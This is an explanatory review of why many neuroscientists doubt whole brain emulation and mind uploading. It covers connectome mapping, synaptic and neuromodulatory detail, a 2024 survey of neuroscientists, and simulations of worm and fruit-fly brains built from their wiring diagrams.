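# Neuroscientists' skepticism about the feasibility of whole brain emulation

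## What whole brain emulation requires and how many neuroscientists doubt it

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology that would scan a brain in fine detail and then run a computer model that behaves as the original did because the same causes are at work inside it. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set out a roadmap for the technology, and later authors have largely kept its definitions. Some researchers want to use emulations for experiments that would be slow or harmful to run on animals. Others hope for mind uploading, in which a particular person or animal would carry on in a computer as an emulation. Many neuroscientists doubt that any of this will happen, though they do not all doubt the same thing.

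### Neurons, synapses and the chemistry around them

A neuron is a cell that sends signals as spikes, electrical pulses lasting about a thousandth of a second. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A synapse is the contact through which one neuron passes a signal to another. Synaptic strength is the size of the electrical response that one signal causes in the receiving neuron. A connectome, or wiring diagram, is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

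Plasticity is change in synapses or neurons caused by their own activity, over milliseconds to years. BrainFacts' *Uploading the Brain* gives a simple account in which recalling a memory strengthens the connections among the neurons involved, and the connections weaken if the memory is not recalled. In neuromodulation, diffusing chemicals such as dopamine or neuropeptides (small protein-like molecules) change how neurons and synapses respond. As a result, the same circuit can behave differently from one hour to the next even though its wiring diagram has not changed.

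### From a living brain to a running model

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a book-length review of the field, divides whole brain emulation into three steps: recording activity in the living brain, mapping its structure after death, and building and testing the model.

Researchers can record neural activity with inserted electrodes, which detect single spikes but reach a few thousand neurons at most. They can also give neurons a fluorescent indicator that glows with activity and film them through a microscope. This method reaches up to a million neurons but is usually too slow to distinguish successive spikes. The recordings supply numbers that anatomy alone cannot, such as how readily a given neuron fires, and researchers later check the model against them. As of late 2025, no team had recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The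 closest were recordings of about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in *C. elegans*, a worm one millimetre long with some 300 neurons.

Mapping a brain destroys it, because technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. By 2025, complete connectomes existed for the worm and the fruit fly, but the largest dense reconstruction in the mouse covered only one cubic millimetre of a brain that takes up more than 400. Electron microscopy also reveals little about the brain's chemistry, including which transmitter a neuron releases, which receptors sit at a synapse and where to find the ion channels that carry current through the cell membrane. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that synaptic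 strength and the excitability of neurons depend on those details.

In the last step, modellers represent each neuron with one or more equations that have adjustable parameters. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, a physician who led the 2025 review, estimates that even one digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of these parameters. Modellers tune them until the model's activity resembles the recordings. Then they test the model on recordings they held back, or connect it to a simulated body and compare its movements with the animal's. Where no recordings exist, they have to infer the parameters from anatomy, and many different settings will fit. Schons regards this shortage of data as the real obstacle. He estimates that a chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, several times as many as the worm has, yet there is still no great model of the worm.

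### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science, where one machine emulates another by reproducing its low-level functions. In Sandberg and Bostrom's usage a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the causal dynamics inside it, at some suitable level of description. They also give a mathematical version. Suppose a brain has a state x(t) that changes by a rule f under inputs I, and produces outputs O by a rule g:

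x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has a state X, a rule F for how that state changes, and a rule G for its outputs. It simulates the brain if, given nearly the same starting state and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same as the brain's rule of change, f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A model that matches the brain's outputs only because G was chosen to produce them is not an emulation.

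Real brains probably cannot meet a strict reading of this definition. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two copies with minutely different starting states drift apart, and no model could follow a particular brain for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the emulation does is something the original might have done.

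Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a large language model, a program that predicts text, trained on someone's diary. The model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if someone asks it about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the structure of its writer's brain.

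How much of the inside a model has to copy is partly a matter of convention. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies the review, set five conditions for a "minimal brain emulation". The model must:

- cover approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- include the diversity of cell types;
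- use at least point neurons, which are model neurons that ignore the cell's branching shape;
- run at the timescale of spikes.

On the website, a "whole brain" means 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume, but the threshold in the review was 90% of the neurons. The list of minimum requirements leaves out plasticity and neuromodulation, so a model that never learns anything could pass. A model that meets the minimum isn't necessarily accurate, and the authors treat accuracy as a separate quantity to measure afterwards. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons sets a higher bar for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation, which needs plasticity, neuromodulation and a virtual body.

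The 2008 roadmap also describes two kinds of emulation, and the difference matters for uploading. A "species generic" emulation of a mouse would act and learn as mice in general do, while an "individual" emulation would be recognisable as one particular mouse, with most of its memories and skills.

### Impossible, remote, or lost at death

A neuroscientist who dismisses uploading may mean that it is impossible in principle. Sandberg and Bostrom list the assumptions that such a critic could deny, of which the two most important are computability and scale separation. Computability is the assumption that a digital computer could calculate the brain's activity to any desired precision, or at least that anything uncomputable in the brain makes no difference to behaviour. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis rejects it. Scale separation is the assumption that details below some level don't matter.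 It holds for a laser, whose light physicists can predict without following each atom, but not for a turbulent fluid, whose large motions nobody can predict without simulating the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if scale separation failed for the brain.

Other critics accept that emulation is possible in principle but think it will take centuries or longer. They include Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist who argues that a wiring diagram is not enough. How far off emulation looks depends on how much detail it needs, which nobody knows. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, participants roughly agreed on a level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of small molecules inside cells. Two participants thought the model might have to go down to protein complexes, at least to begin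 with.

Researchers still disagree. Six at MIT gave their views in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*. Jeffrey Brown II, a doctoral student who works on wiring diagrams, said there is no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means. Ila Fiete, a professor of brain and cognitive sciences, thought uploading could be possible. Her colleague Alan Jasanoff found it "hard to imagine how this could be done" with present knowledge, but added "never say never".

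Another doubt applies specifically to preserved brains. Uploading someone in the distant future would require preserving their brain until then, and the leading candidate method is aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes the brain chemically and then stores it at about -135°C without ice. The procedure stops all activity, and the electrical and chemical gradients across the cell membranes dissipate. Someone could expect emulation to work for an animal whose brain researchers recorded at length while it lived, and still think that a preserved brain has lost something essential. Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation disputes that preservation loses anything essential.

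### A survey of 312 neuroscientists

In *What are memories made of?* (PLOS One, 2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie report the first formal survey of what neuroscientists believe about the physical basis of long-term memory. They asked about emulation to make respondents commit to a position, and compare the question to asking electrical engineers whether data survive on a hard drive without power.

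Between August and October 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published on the physiology of memory and to people with abstracts at Computational and Systems Neuroscience, an annual conference. In the first group, 33 of the 273 with working addresses responded (12.1%), and in the second, 279 of 3,830 did (7.3%). Response rates this low can leave enthusiasts overrepresented, but nobody could have joined because of an interest in uploading, since the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory and offered payment of $75 or $20. However, only 230 of the 312 respondents finished, and those who found the emulation questions silly may have been the most likely to give up. Finishers and non-finishers did not differ significantly in age, education, publications or type of research, but they could still have differed in their views on emulation.

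The authors also have a stake in the answer. Emil Kendziorra is affiliated with the European Biostasis Foundation, which promotes brain preservation. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* noted that Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*. He is open about his interest, writing "I want brain preservation for life extension to work" in *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?*, an article on a later survey.

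With those cautions, outright disbelief looks uncommon. Only 10.3% of respondents put the chance of a human emulation ever being achievable below one in ten, and the definition they had in front of them was a demanding one, with behaviour indistinguishable from that of the biological brain. The authors then asked by what year respondents would be 10%, 50% and 90% confident that an emulation of at least one member of a species had existed. The median answers were:

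| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

Respondents chose from a fixed list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so the date for human emulation means roughly "in a century".

People who work on emulation expect it sooner. The median respondent expected an emulation of *C. elegans*, which has some 300 neurons, by 2045, whereas according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the review, emulations of animals with up to a million neurons, such as flies and small fish, may arrive within the decade. Schons thinks a human emulation is likely in the next few decades. The Allen Institute, a Seattle research institute where one of the review's authors works, reports a belief among scientists that it is "a matter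 of when, not if". Some of the gap may come from definitions, since a minimal emulation is far easier to achieve than an indistinguishable one. Financial interests may also contribute, since Schons owns the firm that coordinated the review and his co-author Philip Shiu holds equity in Eon Systems, a company that works on brain emulation.

Respondents disagreed about whether preserved brains would retain memories. They were asked to imagine that aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation had worked perfectly on a laboratory animal, and to estimate the probability that its brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median estimate was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Memory experts gave a median of 30%, compared with 50% for the conference group. The difference was not statistically significant, though with so few experts the test could easily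 have missed a real one. Respondents also tended to assume that their colleagues agreed with them, with a correlation of 0.76 between their own estimates and their guesses at everyone else's.

The next question was whether a preserved brain could yield an emulation that accurately reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour, given plenty of recordings from other members of its species. The median was 40%. It rose to 62% with recordings made from the same animal before its death. That rise is the survey's closest measure of doubt about dead tissue alone. The 40% is oddly close to the 41% for decoding some memories, because reproducing all of an animal's memory behaviour ought to be much harder than reading out part of it. The recordings from other animals may account for part of this. Many people may also have given both questions the same rough guess.

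Respondents' views on memory explain some of the division. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients' long-term memories survive, which suggests that lasting memory does not depend on continuous activity. Consistent with this, 70.5% agreed that the structural basis of lasting memory is mainly lasting change in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular detail, though some of them added that this was "wild speculation". Only 45.6% agreed that it would be possible, even in theory, to read a specific memory from a static snapshot of the whole brain, biomolecules included, and 32.1% disagreed. When asked what a snapshot might lack, 46.5% of respondents chose recordings of changing activity, 43.0% chose knowledge of the animal's experiences and mental states, and 5.2% chose quantum-level properties. Evidently many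 neuroscientists think that memories are stored in the brain's structure but could not be read from it without further information.

The neuroscientists also disagreed on how detailed the snapshot must be. Most thought it could leave out the atomic make-up of molecules, and most thought it had to include structures of about 500 nanometres. The finest details that a majority wanted at least some measurements of were the types and locations of individual biomolecules. That fits poorly with the view of the 70.5% who put connections and synaptic strengths ahead of molecular detail, and an electron-microscope connectome cannot show that much.

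## Kenneth Miller's case that a wiring diagram is not enough, and the replies

Kenneth Miller of Columbia University studies the kind of brain-circuit models that an emulation would need. In an October 2015 New York Times essay, *Will You Ever Be Able to Upload Your Brain?*, he saw no reason why emulation "could not someday, in the very far future, be achieved", but suggested that it might take "thousands or even millions of years". He argued that mapping a human brain's wiring would be a huge task in itself, and that the finished map would still omit how synapses change strength, the molecules that control those changes and the chemicals that act on whole circuits at once.

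The Brain Preservation Foundation replied as an institution about two weeks later, in *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think* (2015). Its president, Kenneth Hayworth, who images brain tissue with electron microscopes, made his own case that December in *An argument for the scientific and technical plausibility of mind uploading* (2015). He was answering a different critic, Peter Kassan, who had dismissed uploading as "science fantasy" in *Skeptic* magazine, but much of Hayworth's argument is also relevant to Miller's.

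### How much brain anyone has mapped

Miller pointed out that the best map of brain tissue at the time contained 1,700 synapses, and that a human brain has more than a hundred billion times as many. His "wild guess" was that mapping brain-size connectomes would take centuries. The biologist P. Z. Myers quoted the passage in *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* on Freethought Blogs, and added that the mapped sample was only about 12 micrometres across.

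Ten years later the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports half a billion synapses, and Neuroscience News' *World’s Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue* gives a more exact figure of 523 million. That is about 300,000 times Miller's 1,700. On his figures a human brain has at least 170 trillion synapses, roughly 300,000 times as many again. If the number of synapses mapped grew by the same factor over the next decade, someone would map a human brain in about 2035.

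That is very unlikely. Most of the 523 million synapses are software detections on neurons that nobody has checked, since the MICrONS team proofread only some of the cells. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* reports that, of more than 10,000 pairs of neurons that seemed to share four or more synapses, about 97% were errors in which the tracing had merged separate cells. The map as a whole is not that bad, because such pairs are rare and mergers are the kind of mistake that creates them. But anyone who used the raw map uncorrected would get almost all of its most heavily connected pairs wrong.

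Mapping a brain would also take a great deal of time, storage and money. The New York Times (2025) reported that mapping a whole mouse brain would take "decades or centuries" with current methods. The data could run to exabytes (millions of terabytes), and Google Research expects a human brain to need up to a zettabyte (a thousand exabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of reconstruction at roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on larval zebrafish, down from $16,500 in the first worm connectome. Even at that price, reconstructing the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. Hayworth estimated that 3,000 of the fastest electron microscopes of 2015 would need ten years just to photograph one human brain.

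No team appears to have finished mapping a larger piece of mammalian brain in 2026. Google and its partners have set out to map 10 to 15 cubic millimetres of mouse brain. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of the male fruit fly's central nervous system but described the mouse research as ongoing.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, replied to Miller that complexity must be judged against the pace of progress. He wrote that people two hundred years ago thought flying machines more or less impossible, and he expected brain uploads within "a century or two at most". Judged on mapping alone, progress over the last decade supports Marcus's view, although proofreading will have to become far cheaper for the trend to continue.

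Myers thought Miller had invited this reply by relying so heavily on the number of parts. In his own answer to Marcus, on Freethought Blogs, Myers said that cheap genome sequencing has not revealed how a genome gives rise to a cell. Uploading also requires a copy of one particular brain, and Myers believed this meant capturing the position and state of every molecule in an instant. A reader objected that the copy need only be as close to the original as a person on waking is to the same person the night before. Myers allowed that there might be some "slop", but doubted that anyone could achieve even that accuracy. The surgical patients whose memories survive deep cooling are evidence against his molecular requirement, since their brains presumably do not restart from the exact molecular state in which they stopped. His point about genomes is harder to dismiss, and Miller made a similar one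 about connectomes.

### Synapses that change from one spike to the next

Even with a complete wiring diagram, a modeller would need to know the strength of every synapse. Miller wrote that a connectome might give the average strength, but that the actual strength can change sharply within milliseconds, and changes differently at different synapses. He compared using one fixed number to describing air traffic by the average number of flights between each pair of airports.

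Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram published a standard model of one such change, called synaptic depression, in 1997. A synapse has a limited stock of transmitter ready for release. Each spike uses a fraction U of whatever is available, and the stock then recovers with a time constant τ. If R is the available fraction just before a spike, and Δt is the time until the next spike, then:

response = A × U × R

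next R = 1 − [1 − R(1 − U)] × e^(−Δt/τ)

A is the response that the synapse would produce if it released its whole stock at once. Take a synapse with U = 0.5 and τ = 800 ms, and let spikes arrive every 50 ms. The first spike finds a full stock, so R = 1, and leaves half of it. In 50 ms the synapse recovers only about 6% of what is missing, so the second spike finds R = 0.53. The third finds 0.31. A second synapse, with U = 0.1 and a value of A five times as large, gives the same response to the first spike but then behaves quite differently:

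| Spike | Response when U = 0.5 | Response when U = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Third | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| After many | 0.11 | 0.39 |

With two seconds between spikes, even the first synapse would recover to 0.96. No single number describes either of them.

Electron microscopy provides some of the model's parameters. Hayworth (2019), in *Aspirational Neuroscience Prize*, explains that many synapses sit on dendritic spines, small protrusions from the receiving neuron, and that larger spines carry more of the receptors that produce the electrical response. Spine size is therefore a guide to A. Zeleznikow-Johnston, in *The Memory Decoding Challenge*, cites a 2020 study by Holler and colleagues that found a linear relationship between a synapse's size and its strength in the neocortex. The images also show how many packets of transmitter lie against the membrane,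 which roughly indicates U. They do not show τ, which depends on how quickly the synapse's molecular machinery replaces what it has used. A modeller has to take τ from recordings, usually of other synapses of the same type.

The Brain Preservation Foundation replied that modellers no longer use a single fixed strength, and pointed to the Blue Brain Project, Markram's detailed simulation of a piece of rat cortex. This doesn't really answer Miller, who doubted that anyone could get the right numbers out of a connectome, not that a model could hold them. Blue Brain took its numbers from recordings of the main types of connection in rat tissue. Those may be good enough to emulate rats in general, but they don't include the differences between individual synapses that Miller had in mind.

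Hayworth answered more directly that learning mostly changes a synapse's lasting strength, and that this strength can be inferred from the synapse's size. His best evidence was an experiment on mice in which researchers put a light-sensitive protein into only those spines in the motor cortex that had recently grown during learning. A flash of light shrank these spines, and the mice then did worse at the task they had just learned, relative to a control task. So the enlarged spines were necessary for the skill. The experiment does not show that they were sufficient, or that anyone could have worked out the skill by looking at them.

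In the 2019 document, Hayworth himself calls the evidence that memory lies in visible structure "nowhere near sufficient to prove" it. He cites a possible exception that Johansson and colleagues reported in 2014. They trained single neurons in the cerebellum to pause after a fixed delay, and the learned timing seemed to be stored inside the cell rather than in the strengths of its synapses.

### A thousand proteins and the problem of old memories

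Each synapse contains more than 1,000 kinds of protein, most of them invisible in an electron micrograph. Miller suggested that synapses need this machinery partly to control how easily they change. If each new memory resets a random 10% of the synapses in a region, only about 0.5% (0.9^50) of the synapses that stored an old memory remain untouched after 50 more memories. If each new memory resets only 0.1%, about 95% remain untouched, but every memory starts out in a hundredth as many synapses and may be too weak to retrieve.

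Stefano Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott proposed a solution in 2005, a model in which a synapse has hidden states as well as a strength. If experience keeps pushing the synapse in the same direction, it becomes harder to change, while other synapses stay flexible and record new events. Two synapses of equal strength can therefore respond very differently to the next experience. Miller concluded that without knowing the hidden state of every synapse, nobody could reconstruct a mind that goes on learning.

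The Brain Preservation Foundation replied that the brain is noisy and highly redundant, so it is unlikely to depend on individual molecules. That is reasonable, but Miller's argument does not depend on individual molecules either. A hidden state could consist of hundreds of copies of a protein, which would survive considerable noise. The Foundation also asked whether people would accept revival with their memories intact but with "species average" versions of the structures that regulate learning. If Fusi and his colleagues are right, new experiences would then overwrite the old memories, because the synapses would have only average resistance to change.

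Some of the hidden state may be visible in the shape of a synapse's spine. Hayworth describes thin "learning spines" that either retract or grow into larger, mushroom-shaped ones, which can last for the rest of an animal's life. The shape is therefore a clue to how stable the synapse is, though it gives less detail than Miller was asking for.

For the rest, a preserved brain would have to keep the molecules themselves. Robert McIntyre and Greg Fahy described aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation in 2015. They pump glutaraldehyde, a fixative that links proteins together, into an anaesthetised animal's brain through the carotid arteries. After 45 minutes they begin replacing the water in the solution with antifreeze, raising the antifreeze concentration over four hours to 65%, enough to keep ice from forming in storage. Hayworth watched the procedure, examined samples from several of the brains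 under the electron microscope and found the circuitry uniformly well preserved. His foundation had helped fund the research and awarded the method its Brain Preservation Prize in 2018.

Myers claimed that chemical processing destroys the information about proteins and ions. Hayworth's evidence suggests that Myers was wrong about many of the proteins, because glutaraldehyde locks them in place and researchers have since labelled particular proteins in tissue fixed this way. Myers was right that the information about ions is lost, because their gradients dissipate, so an emulation would have to start from typical values.

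Preserving proteins is also much easier than reading them at every synapse. In Brain Inspired's *BI 227 Decoding Memories* (2025), a recorded panel discussion, Andrew Payne of E11 Bio, a non-profit that develops brain-mapping tools, said his group could detect 24 proteins in the same sample in which it traced the neurons. That is progress towards what Miller demanded, but it leaves more than 970 proteins undetected if all of them matter, and nobody knows how many do. *The cryopreservation debate*, a blog post about a later Twitter exchange between Miller and Hayworth, attributes much of the disagreement to people's intuitions about how much detail a simulation needs.

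### Neuromodulation and the crab's stomach

Miller also mentioned the "wash of chemicals" from the brainstem that determines whether an animal is awake and attentive, and the hormones that help to drive its motivations. The classic demonstration of such chemicals' effects comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Eve Marder of Brandeis University has studied it for decades, and physiologists have known its wiring for almost as long. When they bathe the ganglion in different neuromodulators, the same neurons with the same connections produce different rhythms. When they cut off its natural supply, the rhythm may slow down or stop. A modeller could not predict the rhythm from a wiring diagram alone, even a perfect one.

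Both sides can use another result from Marder's laboratory. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron model of the circuit, each with a different combination of synaptic strengths and cell properties. More than 400,000 of them generated a rhythm like the real animal's, though their synaptic strengths varied widely. A supporter of emulation can argue that exact measurements are unnecessary because the circuit works with so many settings.

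But about 98% of the versions failed. The settings have to suit one another, and measurement errors need not cancel out. Golowasch, Marder and colleagues found in 2002 that averaging the settings of several working model neurons could yield one that did not work. A modeller who matched only the rhythm also could not tell which of the 400,000 working versions the animal had, and two versions with the same rhythm might react differently to the next chemical. In the terms used earlier, the modeller might have a good simulation without having an emulation. The stomach rhythm is also much the same in every healthy crab, whereas a memory belongs to one animal, so the rhythm's tolerance of different settings is weak evidence that a memory would tolerate them.

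The Brain Preservation Foundation replied to this part of Miller's case only by saying that future models could include neuromodulators if they turned out to be necessary. Ten years later, Zanichelli and colleagues found that most models still left neuromodulation out. The problem may be less serious for preserved brains than it looks. People sleep and wake without losing their memories, so the exact level of each chemical at the moment of death probably matters little. An emulation would need data on which receptors each neuron has, and those are proteins that fixation may preserve.

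### A prize for reading a memory from a map

Hayworth's Aspirational Neuroscience group will pay $100,000 to the first team that decodes a "non-trivial" memory from a static map of synaptic connections. Zeleznikow-Johnston says a team could qualify by examining a preserved zebra finch and working out the song that particular bird had learned, or by examining a rat's hippocampus and working out which route the rat had taken through a maze. Success would show that at least one kind of learned detail survives in structure and that people can read it. Failure would be harder to interpret, since the map might have been too small or had too many errors.

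In 2019 Hayworth planned to give four further prizes of $25,000 every year for ten years, for research that brings decoding closer. By March 2025 the group had given them only twice, in 2019 and 2023. It gave them again that November. INB's *Institute Research Recognized at Society for Neuroscience 2025* (2025) names three winners, Sebastian Seung, Srinivas Turaga and Sven Dorkenwald, who all work on connectomes.

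Some neuroscientists doubt that a memory stays in one set of synapses long enough for a static map to be the right place to look for it. The Transmitter's *What makes memories last* describes "representational drift", in which the neurons that respond to a familiar place gradually change even though the place stays the same. None of the eight researchers the magazine consulted thought memory was wholly fixed or wholly drifting. Drift makes decoding harder because what a researcher learns about a neuron's role one month may be out of date the next. But the memory could still be present in the brain's structure at any given moment.

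In the panel discussion that Brain Inspired released in December 2025, one connectome researcher guessed that even a complete mouse connectome would not be enough to read out a memory. Michał Januszewski of Google thought a whole brain was unnecessary and suggested mapping a small region with a well-understood function, such as the part of the amygdala that learns fear. For a zebra finch, he would count recovering the number and length of the syllables in its song as a success. The host said he was the only person there to voice pessimism. In 2015 the Brain Preservation Foundation had expected validated models of long-term memory storage, starting with simple animals, within ten years. The $100,000 prize was still on offer when that decade ended, and no winner has come to light since.

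## Simulating worms and flies from their connectomes

There is still no generally accepted emulation of *C. elegans*, which ought to be the easiest animal to emulate. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and biologists published their connectome in 1986. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models that combine the connectome with a simulated body now reproduce specific behaviours, but that alone does not make them emulations.

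In 2015 Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist at McGill University who studies the worm, used this record to argue against uploading in *MIT Technology Review*. He wrote that if we could upload or even roughly simulate any brain, it should be the worm's. He thought the problem was that a synapse on a map suggests one neuron may affect another but reveals "little or nothing" about how.

In *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, Hayworth called the worm example "incredibly misleading". He argued that the worm is hard to simulate because researchers know too little about how its types of neurons and synapses work. He thought decades of side experiments could supply this knowledge, which would let researchers interpret an individual worm's connectome. He said this already works for the retina, whose cell types physiologists know so well that he expected they could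 tell from an electron-microscope map alone which ganglion cells respond to a bright spot and which to a dark one.

Hendricks replied in the comments that he and Hayworth mostly agreed, since both thought the bare connectome insufficient. But he doubted that learning always leaves a visible trace. When worms learn to avoid a taste, one form of the insulin receptor moves to a particular set of synapses. He knew of no evidence that those synapses change shape, though he thought nobody had checked with an electron microscope. Another commenter, a co-inventor of aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, noticed that the two men used "connectome" differently. Hendricks meant a graph of which neurons connect, while Hayworth meant everything an expert could infer from the images, given complete knowledge of each type of neuron. Nobody can test Hayworth's version until that knowledge exists, and it is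 probably easiest to get in the worm.

### Stimulating the worm's neurons one by one

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (2022), Randi, Sharma and colleagues directly measured how signals travel through the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons fire when light hits them and glow when active. They held each worm still, activated one neuron every 30 seconds and filmed the rest. Combining recordings from 113 worms, they covered 23,427 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,314 of those pairs, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

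The team then ran the same experiment in a simulation built from the connectome, taking the strength of each connection from anatomy and its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene expression. Pairs of neurons with a strong predicted response tended to have a stronger real one, but overall the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair. When the team let a computer choose the best-fitting strength and sign for every connection, without adding new connections, the match improved but remained poor. Their fitting method made some simplifying assumptions, so a better one might have improved the match further.

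Some of the missing signals travel outside the synapses. The neuron RID has few and weak outgoing connections, yet stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron with no direct wiring to it. In mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, those responses shrank or disappeared. Across the head, Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that communicated in normal worms but not in the mutants, a number they regard as a minimum.

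Other researchers had already mapped where such signalling could occur by finding which neurons make each neuropeptide and which have a matching receptor. The AVD neurons, predicted from that map to be among the busiest hubs, appeared often among the 53 pairs. The map shows only that the machinery is present, but the stimulation experiments show that neurons use it and that it can act within seconds.

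This result supports Hendricks's view of the bare connectome. The problem may be less severe in larger animals, because chemicals diffuse across a worm's head quickly and a mammal's brain is much bigger. The result also offers supporters of emulation a possible approach, since a simulation built from the measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than one built from the wiring.

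But such measurements need a living animal, preferably a small, transparent one. Even in worms, the atlas is an average over many immobilised animals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that recordings from freely moving animals are still limited, and that researchers very rarely have both a connectome and activity recordings from the same individual. They expect the mapping of large brains to stay well ahead of single-cell recording in them for the foreseeable future.

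### A fly brain with one adjustable constant

The fruit fly has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm, but simulations of its brain have had more success. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated almost the whole adult brain. The finished FlyWire connectome has 139,255 neurons, and they used an earlier version with 127,400. Each one is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, slowly loses charge and fires at a threshold:

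dv/dt = [g − (v − V)] / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V is its resting voltage of −52 mV, and g is the input still acting on it. The voltage responds with a time constant T of 20 ms, and the input fades with a time constant τ of 5 ms. When an upstream neuron fires, g jumps after a short delay by an amount w:

w = number of synapses × (+1 or −1) × 0.275 mV

The sign is +1 if the upstream neuron is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. The neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 mV, then returns to rest. With these numbers, a spike through a single synapse raises the voltage by at most 0.04 mV, so a resting neuron needs spikes through about 160 excitatory synapses at once to fire.

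The 0.275 mV is the only constant that Shiu and colleagues adjusted. They chose it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis to feed, at about 80% of its maximum rate. The rest came from the following sources:

| Feature | Source |
|---|---|
| Connections and synapse counts | Measured in one fly by electron microscopy |
| Excitatory or inhibitory | Predicted by software from the images, with glutamate assumed to be inhibitory |
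| Threshold, time constants and delays | Earlier fly studies and models, with the same values for every neuron |
| Activity without input | Assumed to be zero |
| Cell shape, electrical synapses, neuropeptides, neuromodulation, hunger and other internal states | Left out |

Even so, the model did well on feeding. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make the fly extend its proboscis. The model correctly predicted that all ten would respond and that eight could activate MN9. This result depended on the wiring. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation that used the real connection weights, but in only one of 100 when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the weights at random.

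The model also correctly predicted things that nobody knew. It predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which researchers had thought attracted flies to low salt, would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not block the response to strong sugar. Experiments on real flies confirmed both predictions. In the antennal grooming circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same target through 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the target, though the connectome alone might suggest that both would activate it, and recordings confirmed this.

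The model's failures mostly follow from its assumptions. The simulated neurons are silent until something excites them, and inhibiting a silent one has no effect, so the model missed a neuron that probably works by inhibiting an inhibitor. It also missed Usnea, a neuron that seems to depend on neuropeptides. The results also depend heavily on the guess that glutamate is inhibitory. When the team treated it as excitatory instead, the model no longer predicted that bitter tastes suppress feeding.

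Feeding and grooming are largely innate, and the same wiring produces them in every fly, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). Mineault contrasts the fly's brain, whose wiring varies little between individuals, with the mammalian cortex, which depends more on learning. The fly model is therefore good evidence that a connectome can reveal an innate circuit, but much weaker evidence that one could reveal what an individual has learned.

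### When the wiring leaves the activity open

Even an exactly correct connectome can allow many patterns of activity. Suppose two neurons excite each other, and each multiplies the signal it receives by some gain before passing it on. With the same wiring diagram, a signal dies away if each round trip brings it back at 90% of its former size, but grows if it comes back at 110%.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how much recording is needed to settle such questions. One artificial network, the "teacher", stood for a brain. A second, the "student", had the same connectome but not the same gains or other single-neuron properties. They adjusted the student until it reproduced the activity of a few recorded teacher neurons, then checked its predictions for the rest.

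With enough recorded neurons, the student predicted the unrecorded ones well above chance, while a student without the connectome failed. The number of recordings needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the size of the network, so a thousand neurons whose activity always rises and falls together would need very few. The theory also identifies which neurons are most worth recording.

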